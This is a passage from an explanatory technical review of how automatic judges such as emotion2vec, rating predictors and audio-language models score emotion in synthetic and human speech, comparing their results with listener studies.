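| The same speech after manual filtering | All three | About 50% |

The vocoder accounted for 1.5 points of the drop and flow matching for none. Almost the entire drop came when the language model predicted the tokens. IndexTTS 2 showed the same pattern.

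In the last three rows, the reference recording was the original clip, which gave the system an example of the right emotion in the right voice. When the reference came from a different speaker, flow matching lowered accuracy only a little, though slightly more on average than the vocoder did, and accuracy on speech generated from text fell to around 30%.

The result for the true tokens also suggests that converting speech to tokens need not destroy the emotion, though this may not hold for every system. *AffectCodec* (2026) argues that developers design most tokenisers to make speech sound right rather than to preserve emotion, and that low-capacity codes preserve it less well. For CosyVoice 3, a later release, *Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between emotion2vec embeddings of RAVDESS recordings before and after tokenisation.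 This agrees with the stage test, but the support is weak without the similarity between two unrelated clips for comparison.

The stage test rules out one simple explanation, that the faint buzz or smoothness of synthetic audio causes the judge's errors. It doesn't show whether the judge or the generator is at fault, because token prediction is also the stage at which a generator can perform badly. Only the manual filtering distinguishes between these two explanations.

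### What the filtering implies

Removing the clips that annotators said did not convey the requested emotion raised the judge's accuracy from about 35% to about 50%, so part of the low score came from faults in the generated speech. Those clips account for about 15 of the 49 points lost between human recordings and generated speech.

The two figures also limit how many clips can have survived. If *k* is the share that the annotators kept and *a* is the judge's accuracy on the clips they rejected, then:

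0.35 = *k* · 0.50 + (1 − *k*) · *a*

Since *a* can't be negative, *k* is at most about 0.7, so the annotators rejected at least about three clips in ten. If they rejected half, the judge gave the target label to 20% of the rejected clips and 50% of the accepted ones. Whatever share they rejected, the judge matched the target more often on clips that people found convincing, so its labels carry some information about synthetic speech.

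Across whole systems, however, Ge and colleagues found no strong positive relationship between the share of a system's clips that annotators accepted and the judge's accuracy on that system. A developer who used the judge to choose the most expressive system could therefore have chosen badly, although the comparison covers only a few systems.

### What the embeddings contain

Ge and colleagues suspected that emotion2vec's embeddings represent how a clip was made more clearly than what emotion it conveys. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, synthetic clips clustered apart from human ones. Each cluster came from one synthesis system and contained every emotion.

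They then trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings of a set of clips balanced across emotions and systems. The probes' average recall per class was:

| What the probe had to identify | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Human or synthetic speech | 99.81% |
| Vocoder | 96.25% |
| Synthesis system | 75.01% |
| Emotion | 59.86% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing is right half the time when telling human from synthetic speech but far less often when choosing among several emotions. The emotion probe performed well above chance.

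A probe also shows only that information is present in the embeddings, not that it misleads the emotion classifier. Probes could identify the vocoder 96% of the time, yet in the stage test, passing human speech through a vocoder lowered the judge's score by only 1.5 points. Some traces of synthesis are evidently easy to detect but have little effect on the judge.

A little algebra shows when a trace does harm. A linear classifier gives each emotion *k* a score from the embedding *z*, using a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for that emotion, and the highest score wins:

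score*ₖ* = *wₖ* · *z* + *bₖ*

Suppose a synthesis system moves every embedding by the same offset *d*. Each score then changes by *wₖ* · *d*. If that change is equal for all emotions, the labels stay the same, even if a probe can easily detect *d*. If the change is larger for some emotions, clips of every kind shift toward those labels. For example, a neutral clip that scores 3 for neutral and 1 for angry is labelled angry if the offset adds 0.5 to the neutral score and 3 to the angry score. This would explain why the judge in the main test correctly labelled half the angry clips and none of the neutral ones, although the study doesn't test it directly.

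The offset can also differ between generators. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) compared synthetic Mandarin stuttering from two systems with human recordings, using embeddings from another speech encoder, WavLM. MaskGCT's speech overlapped with the human recordings much more than CosyVoice2's did. A judge's accuracy on one generator is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

### Attempts to repair the judge

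The simplest fix is to train the judge on both kinds of speech. Ge and colleagues kept emotion2vec frozen and trained new layers on top of it with human recordings from five collections and synthetic speech from CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio. They had only about 4,000 synthetic examples after filtering, compared with 40,000 human ones.

They also tried adversarial training to remove the traces of synthesis. The new layers feed two classifiers, one that predicts emotion and one that predicts the clip's origin, such as whether it is synthetic or which vocoder produced it. The origin classifier learns as usual, but training reverses its correction signal before passing it to the new layers. This teaches those layers features that make the emotion easier to identify and the origin harder. They minimise *L*(emotion) − *λL*(origin), where each *L* is a classifier's error and *λ* sets the balance between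 the two.

The test included two sets of unfamiliar synthetic speech based on CREMA-D text. One came from the two familiar generators, and the other came from four new ones (IndexTTS 2, GLM-4-Voice and the two OpenAI models). The first column averages the results for synthetic IEMOCAP and TESS speech, which resembled the training data.

| Training | Familiar synthetic speech | Familiar generators, new text | New generators, new text |
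|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed speech | 88.7% | 32.8% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial, six versions | 82.6–88.9% | 41.2–51.4% | 43.9–50.2% |

Mixed training works well on speech like the training examples and poorly on other speech. The judge did even worse on new text from familiar generators than on new generators, so an unfamiliar generator can't be the only difficulty. It had trained on human CREMA-D speech and on both of those generators, but never on CREMA-D text spoken by those generators.

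Ge and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't improve generalisation, but their figures are a little more favourable. All six versions gained 8 to 19 points on familiar generators with new text, more than sampling error would explain in a set of about 300 clips. On new generators, the change ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of less than one. These last results matter most to a team testing its own new TTS system, because no published judge has trained on that system's output.

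Replacing emotion2vec with a larger model helped more. After fine-tuning on the same mixture, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, reached 69% on familiar generators with new text and 57% on new generators. Both figures are far below the 96% it reached on familiar synthetic speech.

### Confirming an emotion and naming one

All of these accuracies assume that the filtered clips sound like their targets, which is uncertain because of how the clips were annotated. The annotators were graduate students in the same research group. For each clip, they saw the target emotion and a list of typical cues (for anger, "high energy" and possible shouting) and answered yes or no, rather than identifying the emotion without knowing the target.

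Knowing the target may have helped the annotators hear it. A tense, hurried clip might pass as angry when labeled "angry" and as fearful when labeled "fearful". A listener in a blind test would have to choose between the two, as the judge does. The annotators were asked for a clear and strong expression, so they may have been strict, but the study has no blind answers to compare with theirs. The human recordings didn't go through the same filter. Filtering them might have raised the judge's score on human speech and widened the gap.

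*Do You Hear What I Mean?*, by Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation. They asked five TTS systems for increasing degrees of an emotion, such as "satisfied", "happy" and "ecstatic", and listeners rated how intense the named emotion was. Ratings rose reliably with the requested degree only for GPT-4o mini TTS, the system on which emotion2vec scored 33% and 46%, so flat speech alone is unlikely to explain those low scores. But since the listeners knew which emotion to rate, the result doesn't show how many would have called an "ecstatic" clip happy without being told the emotion.

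Listeners don't always identify the intended emotion, even in human speech. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) analyses 6,902 acted Italian recordings, each labelled by five listeners. A single listener's label matched the actor's intended emotion 66% of the time, and the most common of the five labels matched it 79% of the time. All five listeners agreed on about a quarter of the recordings.

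These figures change what counts as a good score for the judge. If most blind listeners would name the target emotion in 80% of the filtered clips, a judge that always matched the majority would score 80%, and emotion2vec's 50% would be 30 points short. At 65%, it would be 15 points short. The judge's 15.31% on synthetic TESS speech, where it failed completely on four emotions, would be poor against any plausible listener figure.

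### Blind tests on synthetic speech

Several other studies have asked listeners to name the emotion in synthetic speech, though none used the clips that Ge and colleagues tested. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (2025), Fan and Liu played 38 people neutrally worded Mandarin sentences spoken in five emotions. Listeners named the intended emotion in 79.8% of the human recordings and 72.7% of the clips from Seed-TTS, a system that also predicts speech tokens with a language model. The gap was widest for sadness, at 12 points. The overall drop of seven points is small compared with emotion2vec's, which suggests that people can hear emotion in speech generated from predicted tokens. However, six pilot listeners had already checked that the emotions were distinguishable, and Ge and colleagues tested a different language and system.

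Listeners did less well with IndexTTS 2, one of the generators that emotion2vec failed on. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, the majority vote of three people matched the intended emotion in 64.6% of its clips, even though an automatic classifier had already removed clear mismatches. Agreement among the three was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54). Their confusions were similar to those of other listeners who heard the human recordings the system imitated, with disgust and neutral speech the hardest to recognise. Some apparent synthesis errors may therefore come from the original acting.

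The closest thing to a direct test of the judge comes from Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*. Three TTS systems each spoke 104 sentences in four emotions, imitating emotional recordings from the ESD collection, and the words often conflicted with the tone. Forty listeners named the emotion in a balanced selection of the clips, and a speech emotion classifier fine-tuned on part of ESD labelled all of them. The classifier's figures below are averages over the 416 clips from each system.

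| Source | Listeners | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| StyleTTS2 | 39.4% | 49% |
| CosyVoice2 | 58.1% | 51% |
| F5-TTS | 62.0% | 48% |
| Human recordings | 70.8% | Not reported |

Listeners rated F5-TTS 23 points clearer than StyleTTS2, but the classifier scored the two within a point of each other. Compared with the listeners, the classifier scored StyleTTS2 10 points higher and F5-TTS 14 points lower, so a team could not correct its errors by adjusting every synthetic-speech score by the same amount. The listeners and the classifier didn't label exactly the same clips, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

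*When the Persona Contradicts the Line* (2026) tests synthetic speech in which a character's personality conflicts with the words. An automatic predictor agreed with the majority of listeners on 69 of 90 English items (77%) and 61 of 90 Japanese items (68%), where guessing would agree on about half. The task was narrower than choosing among seven emotions, and with only 90 items per language, each figure has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points. By contrast, *The False Resonance* (2026) found that similarity scores from the emotion2vec+ models matched listeners' judgments only 52% to 65% of the time.

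Blind answers can also serve as training data. In the competition run by Huang and colleagues, four to nine listeners heard each clip from 13 emotional TTS systems and marked every emotion they perceived. Contestants had 12,746 labelled clips to train models that predict the share of listeners who would choose each emotion. All six teams that attempted the task clearly beat the emotion2vec baseline, which had no further training.

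This result is more encouraging about fixing the judges than the experiments with mixed speech, because the test clips came from 14 sources and the training clips from only 10, so some test sources were new. Part of the improvement may still come from sources that were also in the training data, since the published results don't report old and new sources separately. Most of the improved models also still predicted "neutral" too often and "surprised" too rarely.

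## Scoring by similarity or by predicted rating

Instead of a class label, researchers can report emotion similarity, which compares a clip's emotion embedding with that of a reference recording, or a predicted listener rating. Both are continuous, so they can show an improvement in a clip that already has the right label.

### Calculating emotion similarity

Many TTS systems take the emotion from a recording, which then also serves as the reference. The team passes this recording and the generated clip through the same emotion model and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

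cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. *The False Resonance* lists more than 20 recent papers that use the method, on TTS and voice conversion (changing the voice or emotion in an existing recording).

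Raw similarity scores hardly vary. When the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of clips from each of six speech collections, emotion2vec's scores fell consistently between 0.92 and 0.98, because the embeddings share a large common component. For example, suppose every embedding is the sum of one fixed vector of length 5 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the cosine between two clips' individual parts is *c*, the cosine between their full embeddings is (25 + *c*) / 26. Clips with opposite individual parts (*c* = −1) score 0.92, and clips with unrelated parts (*c* = 0) score 0.96.

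Mean-centring removes the common component by subtracting the average embedding, *μ*, before the comparison:

similarity = ((*a* − *μ*) · (*b* − *μ*)) / (‖*a* − *μ*‖ ‖*b* − *μ*‖)

In the example, the centred score is *c* and can range from −1 to 1. The study uses centred scores throughout, and raw scores gave similar or worse results. The same pair of clips can score differently in two papers because *μ* comes from the clips in the evaluation. Absolute values also depend on the model and the processing. Xie and colleagues reported similarities for EmoSteer-TTS that were all below 0.3, far outside emotion2vec's usual raw range.

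### Triplet tests with a distractor

The study tested the measure itself on human recordings in sets of three: a reference, a clip with the same emotion label and a clip with a different one. The measure is right if the same-emotion clip scores higher, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The emotions were neutral, happy, sad and angry.

In some triplets, the researchers gave the wrong clip an advantage by letting only that clip share the reference's speaker or sentence. The table gives accuracy on CREMA-D and on MSP-Improv, a collection of improvised English dialogues. The last column shows results for the version of emotion2vec+ that did best on MSP-Improv. The study didn't test emotion2vec+ on CREMA-D, which was in the model's training data.

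| Triplet design | emotion2vec, CREMA-D | emotion2vec, MSP-Improv | emotion2vec+, MSP-Improv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 55.7% | 55.3% | 63.0% |
| Same speaker and sentence in all three clips | 63.1% | 49.8% | 69.3% |
| Only the wrong clip shares the speaker | 43.9% | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| Only the wrong clip shares the sentence | 3.38% | 20.1% | 53.5% |

emotion2vec scored 3.38%, meaning that in about 97 of 100 triplets it placed the reference closer to the same sentence in the wrong emotion than to a different sentence in the right emotion. A measure unaffected by wording or emotion would score about 50%, so wording must dominate these embeddings. TERA, a general speech encoder with no training on emotion, scored 58.8% on the same test.

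Evaluations of TTS systems usually have the competing systems speak the same sentence, so the speaker test is closer to practice than the sentence test. A system that copies the reference speaker's voice closely but loses much of the emotion could score higher than one that gets the emotion right in a less accurate voice.

The matched triplets, which keep speaker and sentence constant, are the easiest case for the measure, yet emotion2vec scored only 63% on one collection and at chance on the other. A perfect score may be impossible even on these triplets, because a mildly irritated clip labeled "angry" can sound closer to neutral speech than to a shout.

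### Agreement with people

If similarity tracked emotion, it should fall as two clips' ratings for valence or arousal move apart, so the rank correlation between similarity and the difference in ratings should be strongly negative. The researchers tested this on pairs with similar arousal but different valence, and on pairs with the same emotion and valence but different arousal. For emotion2vec the correlation lay between −0.02 and −0.08 on four collections, and the strongest for any model was −0.20.

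Noise in the ratings would weaken such a correlation, so a further test used only pairs of clips with clearly different ratings. In each pair, one clip had the same rating as the reference, and the other differed by at least one point on the five-point scale. emotion2vec chose the matching clip 52% to 56% of the time.

The researchers then compared the measure with people's choices about generated speech. TTS and voice-conversion models produced pairs of clips with the same sentence in a cloned version of the reference speaker's voice. Five researchers picked the clip whose emotion was closer to the reference, regardless of sound quality, or answered that the two were hard to distinguish. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73), and the final set contained 400 triplets, each a reference and two clips, on which at least four of the five agreed.

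The emotion2vec+ models made the same choice as the panel in 52.25% to 65.00% of these triplets, or 209 to 260 of the 400. Guessing would match the panel on 200, give or take about 20, so the weakest model's result is consistent with guessing. The strongest did better than chance but far worse than a typical panel member, who sided with the majority at least 80% of the time because of how the researchers chose the triplets.

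### Why a good classifier can have a poor similarity space

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for emotion (1 for angry, −1 for neutral) and one for the sentence (5 or −5). If the reference is an angry clip at (1, 5), its cosine with an angry clip of the other sentence, (1, −5), is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92. Its cosine with a neutral clip of the same sentence, (−1, 5), is 0.92. A classifier that uses only the first number labels the emotion of every clip correctly, but ranking by cosine always puts a clip with the same sentence and the wrong emotion above one with the right emotion and the other sentence.

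*The False Resonance* hypothesizes that a classification layer can ignore the wording and the voice because it learns how much weight to give each direction in the embedding, while cosine similarity has no learned weights and is dominated by the directions that vary most. It suggests that emotion2vec inherited its acoustic detail from data2vec, the general speech encoder on which Ma and colleagues built it. The detail doesn't fade in the later layers. Agreement with the panel fell from 58.0% with embeddings from the first of emotion2vec's eight core layers to 45.0% with those from the last.

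Embedding similarity is also a weak measure of accent. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, asked 47 listeners from Scotland and Australia to compare 200 generated clips with recordings of the same sentences by the same speakers. Similarity scores from two speaker-recognition models correlated at −0.32 and −0.09 with the listeners' accent ratings, and at −0.11 and 0.05 with their ratings of speaker similarity. One of the three systems that generated the clips was included because it preserves accent but loses some of the speaker's voice. This may partly explain the negative correlations for accent, but not the near-zero correlations for speaker similarity.

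The listeners also marked the parts of words where they heard a difference in accent. The best of seven acoustic and embedding measures had a correlation of only 0.22 with those marks. The listeners agreed little with each other (kappa of about 0.2), so no measure could have matched their marks very closely.

### Learning similarity from listeners' comparisons

In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, some of the same researchers then trained a similarity measure on human judgements. Five people compared two generated clips with a reference on a seven-point scale, from "A is clearly closer" through "same" to "B is clearly closer". The dataset has 2,974 comparisons for training and 848 for testing.

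The resulting model, SES-Judge, keeps a speech encoder frozen and trains small layers on top to produce a new embedding. Its score for a clip *x* is the cosine *s*(*r*, *x*) with the reference *r*, and the difference between two clips' scores predicts the listeners' answer:

Δ = *s*(*r*, *x*ᴬ) − *s*(*r*, *x*ᴮ)

P(answer at or below level *k*) = σ(*θₖ* − *a*Δ)

The levels run from "B is clearly closer" to "A is clearly closer". The function σ turns a number into a probability, and training sets the scale *a* and the six thresholds *θₖ*. The thresholds are symmetric around zero, so swapping the clips reverses the prediction. The training target is the full distribution of the five answers, so disputed comparisons also contribute to training.

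The researchers compared SES-Judge with emotion2vec and with other uses of SES-Judge's own encoder, a version of WavLM already trained to predict emotion ratings. The correlation is Spearman's correlation between the model's score differences and the average human answer. The last column covers the 635 test comparisons in which most listeners favoured one clip.

| What the measure compares | Extra training | Rank correlation | Choices matched |
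|---|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec embeddings | None | 0.306 | 65.5% |
| emotion2vec embeddings | Emotion labels | 0.412 | 66.5% |
| emotion2vec class probabilities | Emotion labels | 0.290 | 62.2% |
| WavLM embeddings | None | 0.359 | 64.3% |
| WavLM embeddings | Emotion labels | 0.459 | 70.6% |
| WavLM class probabilities | Emotion labels | 0.323 | 59.5% |
| WavLM embeddings | Valence, arousal and dominance ratings | 0.482 | 71.7% |
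| WavLM embeddings (SES-Judge) | Listeners' comparisons | 0.530 | 75.0% |

Ordinary emotion ratings of human podcast speech account for most of the improvement over untrained WavLM embeddings, from 64.3% to 71.7%, and the listeners' comparisons add about three points more. This fits the idea that the raw embeddings contain information about emotion but other information outweighs it. Comparing class probabilities works worse than comparing embeddings, probably because it discards differences within a class. For example, a furious clip and an irritated one may both get a probability near 1 for anger.

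The researchers also gave the classifiers the synthetic clips from the comparisons, labelling each with its reference's emotion. This lowered the WavLM embeddings' correlation from 0.459 to 0.356. Generators often miss the reference's emotion, so many of those labels were probably wrong. Listeners' comparisons avoid this problem because they record what people heard.

Each test comparison pairs a clip from a generator unseen by SES-Judge with one from a familiar generator, and the references come from a different collection, so familiarity alone does not explain the 75.0% agreement with listeners. But SES-Judge's choice still differs from the listeners' in one comparison in four, even though comparisons without a clear winner were removed.

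Class probabilities did better in a study of software that disguises a speaker's voice. In *Analysis of embedding-based emotional preservation metrics for voice conversion models*, Nguyen, Bäckström and Martin (2026) proposed comparing a classifier's probabilities for the original and disguised recordings instead of checking whether its label matches the true one, so unlabelled recordings can also be used. They report that the measure correlates well with scores from a MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate several versions of a clip side by side. This comparison may be easier than choosing between two TTS systems because the original and disguised recordings share their words and much of their delivery.

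### Training a model on listeners' ratings

A rating predictor needs no reference recording. Its developers collect clips that listeners have rated, add an output layer to a speech encoder and train the model to predict the ratings. Many predictors estimate overall quality, but the same method works for any question that listeners can answer on a scale.

The 2026 competition run by Huang and colleagues tested this on emotional speech. The clips in its second track covered five emotions and included human recordings. Listeners marked the emotions they heard in each clip and rated its quality and how well it matched the target emotion from 1 to 5. They also rated valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the speaker sounds). Teams had to predict the quality and emotion-match ratings, and predicting the other labels was optional.

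The main measure was utterance-level Spearman correlation over 2,730 test clips. The best entries reached 0.785 and 0.758 on the two required ratings, and Huang and colleagues conclude that emotion match is not necessarily harder to predict than quality. If a single listener's reliability were 0.3, the human ceiling with five listeners would be 0.83, and these results would be close to it. If the reliability were 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.91.

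Most teams beat the zero-shot baselines, which had no training on the competition's data: UTMOS on quality and Gemini 3 Flash on emotion match.

For the marked emotions, the organisers compared the model's value for each emotion, *pₖ*, with the share of listeners who marked it, *hₖ*:

category error = (|*p*₁ − *h*₁| + … + |*p*₅ − *h*₅|) / 5

Suppose three of five listeners mark a clip angry and the other two mark it surprised. A model that gives 0.5 to angry, 0.2 to surprised and 0.3 to neutral has an error of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.12. A model that puts everything on angry has an error of 0.16, and one that puts everything on neutral has an error of 0.40. A model that returned zero for every emotion would have an error of 0.20 on this clip, so an error near 0.20 is not as good as it looks.

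Part of the trained entries' advantage over the emotion2vec baseline may come from the format of the scores. Listeners could mark several emotions, so the shares of listeners who marked each one can add up to more than 1, while a classifier's probabilities can't. Training to reduce the average error on noisy ratings tends to pull predictions toward common answers, which may be why most entries still predicted too much neutral speech and too little surprise. A developer who relied on such a model would underrate a system that expresses surprise subtly but audibly.

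The team that came first on both required ratings used two WavLM encoders and trained its model on each listener's identity as well as the audio. The model learns a short list of numbers for each listener, so it can attribute a low score to a strict listener rather than a bad clip. To score a new clip, it predicts the ratings of 64 listeners and averages them.

### New generators and close comparisons

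The trained entries show that a model can learn to predict listeners' answers about emotion in synthetic speech, given thousands of rated clips. They don't show that the model would work on a new generator, because the published correlations combine familiar and new sources. The test also kept the same five emotions and listener questions. The VoiceMOS Challenge (2026) rules let teams train on any public dataset they disclosed, so teams could have used the human recordings in ESD, one of the two collections that supplied the competition's sentences and reference audio. Huang and colleagues list robustness and generalisation among the open questions. Generators also keep changing after a predictor is trained, so its scores can become less accurate.

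These correlations also pool clips from all the systems, so differences between systems may inflate them. In the competition's first track, listeners rated single clips from six noise-removal systems and also compared pairs of clips on a scale from −3 to 3. The best correlation was 0.779 for the single ratings and 0.487 for the comparisons. Models picked the better clip less reliably when the listeners' preference was weak. Listeners' answers are also noisier on these close pairs, which limits how well any model can match them.

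### Errors that a quality score misses

UTMOS and similar predictors learn from ratings of overall quality, and papers on emotional TTS often report them next to an emotion score. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests which faults these predictors detect. The researchers generated speech with two commercial TTS systems and introduced errors on purpose. They changed the input to make some errors, by altering the phonetic spelling of a word, adding commas in the wrong places, or having the system read "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" in a euphoric voice. They made others by editing the audio, for example by stretching it, fading into another speaker's voice or inserting glitches.

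Three linguists then marked each clip as faultless or flawed on ten aspects of speech. The final set has 860 clips, with equal numbers of faultless and flawed clips for each aspect. Bamgbose and colleagues measured how well four rating predictors and four audio-language models matched the linguists' judgments.

They report Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs of items they put in the same order and subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders. When one ranking has only two labels in equal numbers and the other uses a continuous score, τ can't exceed about 0.71. Dividing τ by that limit lets us work out how often a predictor scores a faultless clip above a flawed one, where guessing would get 50%. The table applies this conversion to UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS, and to NISQA, another predictor of speech quality. Krippendorff's alpha measures the linguists'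 agreement.

| Aspect | How the errors arose | Linguists' agreement | UTMOSv2 | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds of words | Changed input | 0.77 | 50% | 52% |
| Stress within words | Changed input | 0.82 | 56% | 47% |
| Stress within sentences | Changed input | 0.66 | 64% | 60% |
| Phrase boundaries | Changed input | 0.73 | 48% | 57% |
| Emotion suits the words | Changed input | 0.60 | 46% | 49% |
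| Intonation | Edited audio | 0.47 | 70% | 55% |
| Speaking rate | Edited audio | 0.71 | 77% | 67% |
| Expressiveness | Edited audio | 0.46 | 57% | 74% |
| Consistent voice | Edited audio | 0.71 | 54% | 47% |
| Physically possible voice | Edited audio | 0.71 | 72% | 76% |

Neither predictor detected wrong sounds, although the linguists agreed well on those errors, and neither detected emotions that clashed with the words. The emotion test used only 46 clips, so it could have missed a weak ability. The predictors did best on some of the aspects where the errors came from editing the audio. Bamgbose and colleagues think the predictors respond to damage in the signal, which would fit their original use in testing telephone lines. Editing can leave traces in a clip besides the intended fault, so even the 77% for speaking rate may partly reflect those traces.

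Audiobox Aesthetics, another model that scores quality, gave higher scores to clips that faded into a second speaker's voice than to clips that kept the same voice in about three out of four pairs. Among the audio-language models, at least Google's Gemini was more sensitive to mispronounced words, but the models' results changed with the prompt.

The main pattern was the same on the 516 clips where all three linguists agreed. On expressiveness, where the linguists had often disagreed, the correlations became much stronger. NISQA's τ rose from 0.35 to 0.64, close to the maximum, so noise in the labels had hidden a real ability to judge expressiveness, though the unanimous clips may also contain the more obvious errors.

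All the errors are deliberate, and most of the sentences are only seven or eight words long. Bamgbose and colleagues argue that a predictor that misses deliberate errors will also miss subtler ones of the same kind. By that reasoning, a high UTMOSv2 score is no evidence that a sad sentence sounded sad. The competition entries did predict emotion match, but they had been trained on listeners' judgments of emotion match.

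## Judges that respond to the words or the speaker

A judge is biased when its label depends on something other than the target attribute. An emotion judge may react to what a sentence says, to the speaker's gender or to the volume, much as a toxicity classifier may react to a dialect instead of to abuse. In a counterfactual test for such bias, researchers hold the attribute fixed, change only the suspected cue, and count how often the label changes. A judge that always answers "neutral" would pass, so researchers also need the reverse test, in which they hold the cue fixed, change the attribute, and check that the label changes with it.

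### Asking an audio-language model to judge

An audio-language model can judge speech without any training for the task. Researchers write a prompt with the question and the scale, attach the recording, and use a program to extract the score from the model's written reply. To compare two clips, they attach both and ask for "1", "2" or "tie".

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, tested whether such scores match people's. Four speech models each spoke 20 sentences with detailed style instructions, such as to stress a certain word, slow down halfway or sob. The judge received the sentence, the instructions and the recording. It gave 1 if the speech didn't follow the text, and 2 to 5 for speech that showed none, a few, most or all of the requested styles. The judge could reason in writing first, and Chiang and colleagues combined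 five replies per clip. In a second task, each speech model played both roles in a dialogue, and the judge rated how well the speaking style fitted the scene.

Four people did the same ratings for each task. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between two raters.

| Raters | Style instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| One person and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |
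| One person and GPT-4o Audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with a person slightly better than two people agreed with each other. But by the human-ceiling formula, a perfect judge would reach √0.596 = 0.77 on the first task and √0.253 = 0.50 on the second, so Gemini was still some way below the limit. Gemini also had an advantage because its five replies were combined, while each person answered once.

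Both judges and the human raters ranked GPT-4o Audio first among the four speech models on style instructions. They ordered the other three differently, but the human averages for those three were between 2.15 and 2.39, too close to separate with 20 sentences. A larger disagreement was about realism in the role-play task. As a judge, GPT-4o Audio rated 96% of the dialogues from GPT-4o mini Audio, a smaller model in the same family, as likely to be human, compared with 97% of real recordings. People rated 43% of the GPT-4o mini Audio dialogues and 95% of the real recordings as likely to be human.

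Some of the agreement on style instructions could come from the words alone. Two of the speech models sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing, and a judge that ignored the voice could catch that mistake from a transcript.

### When the words and the voice disagree

Ge and colleagues tested two audio-language models, Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio, on recordings whose words usually reveal the emotion and on recordings in which each sentence is read in several emotions. The models averaged 73.3% accuracy on two collections of the first kind and 19.6% on two of the second, TESS and CREMA-D, where guessing among the six or seven emotions would give 14% to 17%. Telling the models to concentrate on the voice made no difference. The collections also differ in their speakers and recording conditions, so the words may not explain the whole gap.

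The same study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on human and synthetic versions of two collections. Gemini's results look quite different from those of emotion2vec, the classifier that failed on synthetic speech.

| Judge | IEMOCAP, human | IEMOCAP, synthetic | TESS, human | TESS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec, trained on human speech | 71.3% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1% | 72.0% | 22.1% | 26.5% |

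Gemini did no worse on synthetic speech than on human speech, probably because synthesis keeps the words. The words carry information about the emotion in IEMOCAP's conversations but not in TESS's fixed phrases. A team that checked only whether its judge's accuracy dropped on synthetic speech would choose Gemini, although on TESS it was not far above chance on either kind of speech.

A cleaner test sets the words and the voice against each other. Corrêa and colleagues had three TTS systems speak each of 104 sentences in four emotions. Some sentences named an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), some implied one, and the rest were neutral. They also gave the clips to four audio-language models, which they instructed to use only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning.

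Each sentence occurs once in every emotion, so the emotion of the words matches that of the voice in a quarter of the clips. A judge that followed only one of them would therefore match the other 25% of the time. The table shows the range of results across the three TTS systems and, for the language models, across all four models.

| Sentences | Language models match voice | Language models match words | Classifier matches voice | Classifier matches words |
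|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion named | 25–29% | 80–100% | 48–53% | 27–31% |
| Emotion implied | 25–38% | 21–92% | 46–53% | 31–33% |
| Neutral | 21–41% | 7–92% | 47–50% | 1–9% |

When a sentence named an emotion, the language models answered almost exactly as judges with no access to the voice would. Across all the clips, their answers were strongly associated with the emotion in the words (a Cramér's V of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1) and barely associated with the emotion in the voice (0.08). The emotion classifier identified the emotion in the voice correctly only half the time, but its mistakes had little to do with the words. The low figure of 21% for implied emotions comes from one model, SALMONN, which followed neither the words nor the voice on those sentences.

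In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) sorted existing collections of human recordings into four conditions to separate the two sources, then asked models multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion. The table covers the five models that accept audio. For neutral sentences, the correct answer from the text alone is always "neutral", so high scores in that cell are easy to get.

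| Recordings | Text only | Audio only | Always giving the commonest answer to the audio questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 81–97% | 17–35% | 17% |
| Words and voice agree | 31–39% | 31–42% | 27% |
| Sarcasm: words and voice conflict | 31–35% | 36–39% | 39% |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds without words | – | 16–23% | 33% |

When the words and the voice agreed, the models did hardly better with the recording than with the transcript. On sarcastic speech, none of them did better from audio alone than a judge that always gave the most common answer. In the last row, the models did poorly even when there were no words to rely on, so reliance on the text can't be the whole problem, and they were also weak at recognising emotion from sound.

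Many judge prompts include the text that the clip should contain, which can make the judge less accurate. On neutral sentences with an emotional voice, adding the transcript to the audio lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9% to 41.7%. A team therefore has to test its own judge with and without the transcript.

### Changing only the voice

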